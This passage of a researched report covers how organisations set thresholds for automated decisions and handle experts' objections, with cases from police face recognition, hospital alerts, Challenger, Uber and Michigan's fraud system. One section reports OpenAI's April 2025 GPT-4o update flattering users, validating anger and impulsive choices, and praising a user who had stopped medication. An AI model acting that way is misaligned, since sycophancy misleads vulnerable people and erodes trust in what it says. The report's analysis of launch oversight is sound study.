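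In March 2026 the replacement was still waiting for the police to test it, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The same answer says that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. This may change, as the government announced a new legal framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards in November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

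### Live face recognition

Police are much more open about thresholds when they scan crowds. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police says it has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police uses the same figure and allows a lower one only "with a full rationale" in the application to deploy the system. Essex Police also publishes its threshold, a score of 55, which can't be compared with 0.64 because the software is different. It paused its deployments after two studies of possible bias disagreed. All this comes from Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, which also reports that no legal standard requires forces to agree with one another.

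In 2023 the laboratory found that the live facial recognition software began to produce significantly more wrong matches for Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Without a written rationale for the threshold, an officer who wanted a few more alerts could lower it slightly into this range without knowing about the bias.

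According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, all but 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

One likely reason police are much more careful with live facial recognition than with database searches is that a live mistake happens in the street and the person affected knows about it. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified, says officers held him for 30 minutes, and he is taking the force to court. Someone who wrongly appears on an operator's screen after a database search will usually not find out. The ICO's audits also found better compliance with data protection rules in live use (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

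### Two kinds of expert

The laboratory's scientists and the investigators were all domain experts, and both groups were right about what they saw. The scientists had no unsolved cases to work on, and they could count every wrong match because their pictures were of known people. Investigators rarely learn that a face they discarded belonged to an innocent stranger, but they do notice when a search for a rapist returns no match.

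Neither the scientists' nor the investigators' expertise settles how many innocent people may come under suspicion for each suspect found. The scientists could say how often each error happens on a given set of pictures, and the investigators knew what the real pictures look like and what a lead is worth. But the acceptable number is a value judgement, like the 19-to-1 ratio implied by Meta's threshold for banning advertisers, and the people in the database have at least as much at stake in it as the experts.

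### Kaiser Permanente: starting from the workload

Hospital staff face the same choice with software that warns them when patients are getting worse. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes one such system, used in northern California by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital operator. Every hour, the system estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours.

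The designers set the threshold at a risk of 8%, based on how many alerts staff could handle. At that threshold, the system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches roughly half of the patients who deteriorate. By the formula in the section on costs, 8% is the best threshold if a missed case is 11.5 times as bad as a needless check (0.92 / 0.08). Hardly any doctor would put the ratio that low when a miss may mean a death and a check takes some of a nurse's time, so the 8% is better understood as reflecting how many nurses there were.

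The alerts go first to nurses at a remote centre, who read the patient's record and, if they are worried, call a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and talks to the doctor. This spares the ward staff many false alarms, which makes the threshold workable.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who crossed the alert threshold where the system was running with patients who would have crossed it where the system wasn't. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The study wasn't randomized, and the result reflects the nurses and protocols as much as the model. Even so, it is good evidence that a system that misses half of all cases can save lives if staff act on its alerts.

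Later work at Stanford supports this. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) compared patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly as ill. Those above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to need an emergency team, intensive care or resuscitation, though the plausible range runs from 1 to 20 points. Any hospital with a fixed threshold and enough patients could run the same comparison.

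### A sepsis model that outsiders tested

Epic, the largest seller of hospital record systems in the United States, offered its customers a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test. Wong and colleagues later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for each correct one. The hypothetical chief medical officer who accepted a 15% miss rate and six false alarms would have had to reject the model on both counts.

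Changing the threshold could not have fixed Epic's sepsis model. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic reported. With a model this weak, a lower threshold catches more cases mainly by flagging more patients overall, whether or not they have sepsis.

Those results apply to the original model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients, but buyers should still check for a problem found in the original. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The figure fell to 53% when the study counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood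 culture, a standard test when sepsis is suspected. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

The original model had done badly in Michigan, but it was of some use in a Cleveland emergency department, where a pharmacist was ready to act on its warnings. In a randomised trial there, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients in the first group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the second. The different results in Michigan and Cleveland are a good reason to test a model locally before choosing a threshold or giving up on it.

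### When there are too few people to check

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients on its wards and nurses who can check 30 of them a day. The model sorts the patients by risk:

| Patients, by score | Risk of deteriorating | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Next 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Next 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Other 120 | 0.5% | 0.6 |

The doctors think a missed case is 49 times as bad as a needless check, so they cautiously set a low threshold of 2%. This produces 80 alerts, which include 7 of the 7.6 expected cases. The nurses can answer only 30 alerts in time, and if they take them in the order they arrive, they find about 2.6 cases (30/80 of 7). A higher threshold that flagged only the 30 highest-risk patients would let them find 5, almost twice as many.

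The best threshold is the higher of the one given by the cost ratio and the one that produces as many alerts as the nurses have time to handle. Letting the nurses see the scores and start with the highest works just as well, because the extra alerts then only add clutter. The threshold should also change with staffing. If only half as many nurses work at night, a threshold that suits the day shift will produce more alerts than they can handle.

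Refining the ranking takes a clinician, because the highest-risk patients are not always the ones a check helps most. Some are so obviously ill that a doctor is already at the bedside. In Michigan, only 7% of the patients with sepsis were people the model flagged and whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. An alert can make a difference for these patients. A hospital should rank patients by how much an alert would help them, if it can estimate that.

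The threshold also depends on the budget. At 30 checks a day, the nurses never reach the 50 patients with a 4% risk. Ten more checks a day, at $50 each, would find another 0.4 cases, at a cost of $1,250 per case. The doctors in this example would surely pay that, but they don't set the number of nurses. A hospital that reports "the clinicians chose the threshold" may be leaving out the budget-holder, who decided how many alerts it could afford.

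### How to move a threshold

If the police chiefs had to decide again, they would need the scientists who measured the errors, investigators who use the leads, the operators who review the matches, and the chief constable who will sign. They would also need someone to represent the people in the database, such as the ICO. A finance officer should attend to explain what more operators would cost, but doesn't need a vote on how many wrong matches are tolerable.

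It would help to make the value judgement before anybody knows which threshold it favours, by deciding how many innocent people an operator may look at, and how many an officer may question, to find one suspect. Those numbers should depend on the purpose of the search. A murder justifies more false leads than a stolen bicycle. Police also use the search to identify missing people and the dead, where a wrong match does little harm if someone catches it early. One threshold for every search is probably a mistake. Forces could use a high threshold routinely and a lower one, with an extra reviewer, for the gravest cases.

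Then the group needs figures for each possible threshold, drawn from real cases as well as test photographs. These should show how many more correct and incorrect matches the threshold produces, how both numbers differ between groups of people, and how many matches each operator would have to review per shift. A hospital needs the same figures for its patients.

Whoever decides should write the decision down, whichever way the threshold moves. For the reversal of October 2024, the public record looks like this:

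| What to record | The police decision of October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old and new threshold | Secret |
| Who asked for the change, and why | Police forces, because they were getting fewer leads |
| Who decided | The NPCC |
| Effect on the number of possible matches | Back up from 14% of searches to 56% |
| How many of the extra matches were the right person | No public figure |
| Wrong matches by group | Known from the laboratory's tests, published 14 months later |
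| Who was informed | Not the ICO |
| When the decision runs out | No public date |

Keeping the exact threshold from criminals may be justified, although publishing it doesn't seem to have hurt live face recognition, but that justification doesn't apply to the other gaps. The fifth row matters most, and a month at the higher threshold was a good chance to fill it in. The police could have left the higher threshold in place for operators, had the software store the matches it would have shown at the lower one, and given a random sample of those to a separate team to investigate. By the time forces complained, the chiefs would have known roughly how many suspects the change was causing them to miss.

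## Launching when an expert objects

The scientists who tested the police's face recognition software could count its wrong matches. A specialist who objects just before a launch often has much less evidence, perhaps only a feeling that something is wrong when all the figures look good.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking up. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes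 how the update got through four kinds of test.

| Test | What OpenAI looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced model designers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Presumably a pass, since OpenAI went on to the next test |
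| A/B test | How a small number of real users responded to it | Good |

OpenAI says only its safety evaluations could block a launch. It also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track progress. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people had a vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

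OpenAI's account of the decision mentions user metrics but no budget, so this was not a case of a finance director overruling a clinician. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, but OpenAI's account doesn't link those cuts to the decision.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. Because only the testers judged the model by a different standard, their opinion deserved more weight than their numbers suggested.

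The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That speed is the best argument for the original decision. A company that can undo a launch in a day can take more chances, and testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens. But a rollback does not take back advice that people have already received. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so if one in 100,000 of them asked that week whether to stop taking a medicine, 5,000 people would have asked.

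### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let volunteers try some releases early.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes. The company had published summaries but no technical details, and had not arranged an independent check. It also had not said who authorised the April release or how well a model had to score to be released.

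OpenAI does seem to have started measuring sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, reports that the main chat model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's own sycophancy measure, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). The harder promise was to stop a launch when test results are good but experts are uneasy, and a good score cannot show whether OpenAI would do that. A list of launches it had delayed for this reason would be much better evidence.

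### Challenger: proving that it was unsafe

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints too stiff to seal in time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. NASA launched anyway, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the decision from participants' testimony.

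The engineers had only thin evidence linking O-ring leaks to cold. On the flight at 53°F, hot gas had blown past O-rings and left a lot of jet-black soot, but a flight at 75°F had also left some. When someone on the call asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

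Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, four senior executives decided by vote, and the engineers had no vote. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launching.

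Lund later explained his change of mind to the inquiry. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which it could not do. When the data are inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. Two sooty flights and no experience at 26°F would have been enough to delay the launch under the usual rule, but not once the burden was reversed. Nobody could have met the new standard. As Feynman pointed out at the hearing, five of the seals did not fail that day, so an engineer who had "proved" that they all would fail would have been wrong.

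Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto, because Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against its advice. But its managers controlled that veto, and the inquiry concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". A veto gives people who want to launch a reason to pressure whoever holds it. The engineers might have been harder to sway, since they were not responsible for the contract.

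The objection also stopped too low in the organisation for top officials to act on it. Before the call ended, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide. Mulloy regarded the matter as settled at his level and didn't mention it when he spoke to the head of the shuttle programme later that night. Four top officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit, though that is easier to say after a disaster.

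NASA might have lost very little by waiting. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested delaying until noon or later in the day. NASA could have postponed one launch without adopting a permanent 53°F limit, which, as Mulloy rightly said, would have been a big decision to make overnight. Feynman's failure estimates show that NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than its engineers did, so even a short delay would have looked wasteful to them.

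### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to be ready to take over. Early versions checked this mainly by sensing whether the driver was moving the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla engineers had proposed better monitoring, including a camera to track the driver's eyes and more sensors in the wheel. According to the newspaper's sources, executives including Elon Musk, the chief executive, rejected the ideas, partly because of the cost and partly because they feared the technology would not work well or would annoy drivers with too many warnings.

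Musk replied on Twitter that the report was false and that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". If eye tracking didn't work, leaving it out didn't make drivers less safe, and warnings that go off constantly can teach people to ignore them. If it worked but was too expensive, Tesla had accepted a narrower safety margin to save money. Anonymous sources and a tweet aren't enough to establish which was true, but a dated test report might be.

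In 2021 Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more warnings and controls, after the road safety regulator concluded that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not agree with the regulator's analysis. The regulator later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. That finding supports the engineers' worry about inattention but doesn't prove that the eye tracking available years earlier would have prevented those crashes.

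### Who can stop a release at an AI developer

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under most of them, senior executives make the final decision. Companies revise these frameworks often, and the table covers four of the 2025 versions.

| Framework | Who makes the decision | Who advises or checks |
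|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Internal and outside experts comment, and the board hears of the decision before the release |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | An "appropriate" governance body, which the framework doesn't name | Staff prepare a safety case for that body |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff submit test results and a recommendation |
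| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | A Safety Advisory Group recommends, and a board committee can reverse the decision |

At Microsoft, the staff who recommend a release must argue that precautions have reduced the risk to low or medium, and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers then decide. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders may be worth some risk of helping attackers. But the executives who weigh the benefits are usually also responsible for revenue, and they can easily count a product's commercial success as a benefit to the world. The low-or-medium limit protects against this only if the people who rate the risk don't depend on the launch.

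Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to a joint signature, because the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together. The protection this gives depends on the officer's independence, as the arithmetic of joint approval showed.

Some of the frameworks are vaguer than the table suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar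 role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a vague promise is hard to enforce. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

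A release like the April update could also fall outside these rules, because they focus on catastrophic harm. Ten days before that release, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks its framework covered, according to Georgetown Law. A chatbot that flatters people is unlikely to count as a catastrophe under any of the four frameworks, even if it slightly harms many people.

### The December 2026 deadline

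On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. Microsoft was not among the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company is to have: internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

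The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Trump called the accord morally binding. The pledges are voluntary, however, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

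The board committee could be the most useful part. At NASA, managers did not pass the objection up because they thought it was theirs to handle. A committee that hears directly from the internal team and the auditor can learn of an objection even when managers don't report it. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives anyone the power to stop a particular release. An auditor who visits twice a year would not have seen the April update before it reached users. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor, like Thiokol, has a customer it doesn't want to lose.

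The companies have yet to publish the accord's standards, so they could still fill this gap by stating who may delay a release, for how long, and who is told if an executive overrules the delay.

### A veto, advice or a written answer

An organisation can let its experts block a launch, or it can let them only advise whoever decides. In an invented example, a company releases 100 updates a year, 10 of which have a serious fault. Its testers are uneasy about 8 of the 10 faulty updates and 27 of the 90 good ones. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has an 8 in 35, or 23%, chance of being faulty. That is more than twice the 10% rate for all updates, but the testers' unease is still mistaken about three times out of four.

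If the testers have a veto, and each veto delays an update by two weeks, the company stops 8 bad updates and delays 27 good ones. If the testers only advise, and a busy manager overrules three in four objections more or less at random, the company stops 2 bad updates and delays about 7 good ones. The ratio of bad updates stopped to good ones delayed is about the same in both cases, so advice improves on a veto only if the person receiving it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

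Under a third rule, any tester may object in writing, and the launch waits until the manager answers in writing. Suppose the answer takes two days and includes a test of the objection, which confirms 6 of the 8 real faults and wrongly confirms 3 of the 27 false alarms. The company then holds back those 9 updates for a further two weeks.

| Rule | Bad updates stopped, out of 10 | Good updates held back for two weeks | Total delay to good updates |
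|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 8 | 27 | 378 days |
| Advice, mostly overruled | 2 | About 7 | About 95 days |
| Written objection and answer | 6 | 3 | 96 days |

On these figures, the written answer causes about as much delay as the advice and stops three times as many bad updates. The veto stops two more than the written answer but adds 282 days of delay, so it is worth having only if a bad update does more harm than delaying a good one by 141 days. That is debatable for a change to a chatbot's tone, but the veto is clearly worth having for a shuttle with seven people aboard or an AI agent that could wipe a hospital's records.

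The comparison leaves out how people react to the rules. A tester with a veto may keep quiet about a mild doubt because mentioning it would hold up everyone's work. A tester who only advises can mention every doubt, but may stop bothering after a few dismissals. Veto holders also come under pressure to approve launches, so they shouldn't have delivery targets. The English mental health trust in an earlier section applies this rule to its safety officer. Experts can also use a veto to protect their own profession or favourite method, so somebody more senior should be able to overrule it, in writing and under their own name.

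The advantage of the written answer depends on having a test that can distinguish real faults from false alarms within days. OpenAI could probably have had one, since Georgetown Law points to public question sets for measuring sycophancy that OpenAI could have run on the old and new versions. But the testers had said only that the model felt off, so someone had to ask them what they meant. A form with three questions would have been enough: what do you think will go wrong, what have you seen that makes you think so, and what result would change your mind? A tester might have written that the model agreed too readily and suggested giving both versions a hundred terrible business plans.

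No test could have settled the matter overnight at Thiokol. When there is no time for a test, the organisation needs a default chosen in advance, because people who choose one on the night already know which answer it will give. If the possible harm is grave and irreversible, the launch should wait until those who want it have shown that it is safe enough. The company can reasonably go ahead with a small change that it can undo in an hour, while watching closely.

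A written objection should also go automatically to someone above the person who answers it. NASA's programme rules now let anyone have a dissenting opinion formally recorded and taken to higher management. In 1986, a one-page objection sent to the head of the shuttle programme might have stopped the Challenger launch.

The main danger is that managers will answer objections with a formality such as "Noted, proceeding." The manager should respond to the evidence, explain why the launch is worth the risk, and state what would make the company reverse it. For the April update, the manager could have committed OpenAI to a rollback if the model encouraged people to do something dangerous in more than a certain share of sampled conversations.

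After a year, the company can count how many objections turned out to be right, including those that managers overruled. It then knows how much weight to give its testers' unease, which OpenAI's managers apparently had to guess. If one tester is right half the time and another is right one time in twenty, the company can give the first a veto and ask the second for more evidence.

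## Paying for human review and monitoring

An organisation approves a launch once, but it pays for human review and monitoring every year. If it cuts the staff who do this work, the safety margin shrinks even though the approved documents stay the same. CVS, for example, planned for 16% more requests in a year when its review team was due to shrink by 9%.

### How long a check takes

Suppose a system flags 5,000 cases a day and a careful check takes six minutes. Checking them all takes 500 hours, which requires 72 reviewers working seven hours each. With only ten reviewers, the company can still truthfully say that a person checks every case, but each case gets about 50 seconds.

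A reviewer probably can't read a benefit claim and the employer's letter that contradicts it in 50 seconds, though that may be enough time to judge a photo. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 flags are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones when they spend six minutes on each flag but only 30% when they spend 50 seconds. Each reviewer costs $40 an hour.

| Team and method | Wrong flags caught, out of 500 | Cost per day |
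|---|---|---|
| 72 reviewers, six minutes per case | 450 | $20,160 |
| 10 reviewers, 50 seconds per case | 150 | $2,800 |
| 10 reviewers, six minutes each on 700 random cases | 63 | $2,800 |
| 10 reviewers, six minutes each on the 700 most doubtful cases | 270 | $2,800 |

Cutting the team to ten and rushing every case saves $17,360 a day but lets through 300 more errors, or about $58 saved per extra error. That might be a fair trade if the errors are wrongly hidden photos, but not if people wrongly lose their benefits.

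The last row assumes that the software can rank cases by how doubtful they are, and that the top 700 contain 300 of the wrong flags. Ten reviewers then do much better by checking those 700 properly than by glancing at all 5,000. The other 4,300 cases go unchecked, so someone has to accept that risk openly. Managers may prefer the 50-second check because it lets them avoid that decision.

### How many checks it takes to prove a low error rate

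Suppose a company wants to show that its system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. A company that checks 3,000 random cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, finding no errors in n cases gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At six minutes per case, checking 3,000 cases takes one reviewer 300 hours, or about 43 working days.

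If one error turns up in the 3,000 cases, the company has to extend the test to about 4,700 cases with no second error. A system that makes one error in 2,000 cases is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A system that makes one error in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A budget for exactly 3,000 checks is therefore too small unless the system is far better than required.

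The result applies only to the version of the system that the company tested, so testing has to start again after a major update. If 5% of the cases involve people over 80, the sample includes about 150 of them, and finding no errors in those cases shows only that the error rate for that group is below 2%. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they miss one in five, the company needs about 3,750 cases to support the same conclusion. A company that samples only flagged cases learns nothing about false negatives.

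Looser limits take much less review to prove. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 cases, or 30 hours, so it helps to decide how low the rate has to be before paying for the review. The English health bodies discussed in an earlier section have about one safety officer for every 70 technologies. If all 70 had to be shown to have error rates below 1 in 1,000, the checks would take that officer about 13 years.

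### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, describes what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

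Uber used to put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made the recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

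The car's software depended on that one person. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alert sounded for the driver during that second.

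By the end of that second, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash, not just to make one less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during self-driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Later tests suggest that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or reduced the car's speed.

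The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for an automated system's failures and get worse as failures become rarer. A reviewer who checks 70 cases a day has the same problem if only one in 1,000 is wrong, because an error would come up only about once every three working weeks.

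Better supervision would have cost little. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this driver's recordings. In an hour a day, a supervisor could have watched 30 randomly chosen two-minute clips, and a clip from a trip like this one would probably have shown the problem.

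Uber had a plausible reason to combine the two jobs, since the tablet did simplify the recording. But the second person was also an extra observer, and having a colleague in the next seat made it harder to watch television at work. The job description didn't mention these benefits, so they were easy to overlook.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. By the rule of three, that many trips without a death show only that the risk is below about one death per 17,000 trips, or roughly 190,000 miles on this 11-mile loop. American drivers average around 90 million miles per death, so this record provided almost no evidence of how safe the cars were.

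When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that it could have safely removed the delay at 45 mph.

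### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for benefit fraud and often decided on its own that someone had committed it. The state needed money after the recession. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

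Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim of the new system was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. The penalty was four times the amount of the suspected fraud, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds. The agency's funds from fraud findings and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year.

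The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

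The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In most reversed cases, the agency still concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. Treating these honest mistakes as fraud was still a serious error because it brought a fourfold penalty.

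Human review seems to have halved the error rate in the table, though investigators may have received a different mix of cases, and they still got nearly half of their cases wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason. In 72% of the reversals in one large batch of these cases, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings over the year. Investigators who accept that method will repeat the computer's mistake, however much time they have for each case. Reviewers need the authority to question the rule as well as the case.

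Checking the computer's findings would not have taken many people. If each of the 40,195 cases had needed an hour, about 14 full-time investigators could have handled them all in the 22 months of automatic decisions. At three hours per case, the work would have taken 41, about a tenth of the number of jobs the state wanted to cut. But proper checks would also have led the agency to cancel many of the fines, and the lost revenue would probably have cost it more than the salaries.

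Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The court could not tell which of two directors had received the advice. The later director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had automatic decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the federal labour department told the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. The agency disputed this.

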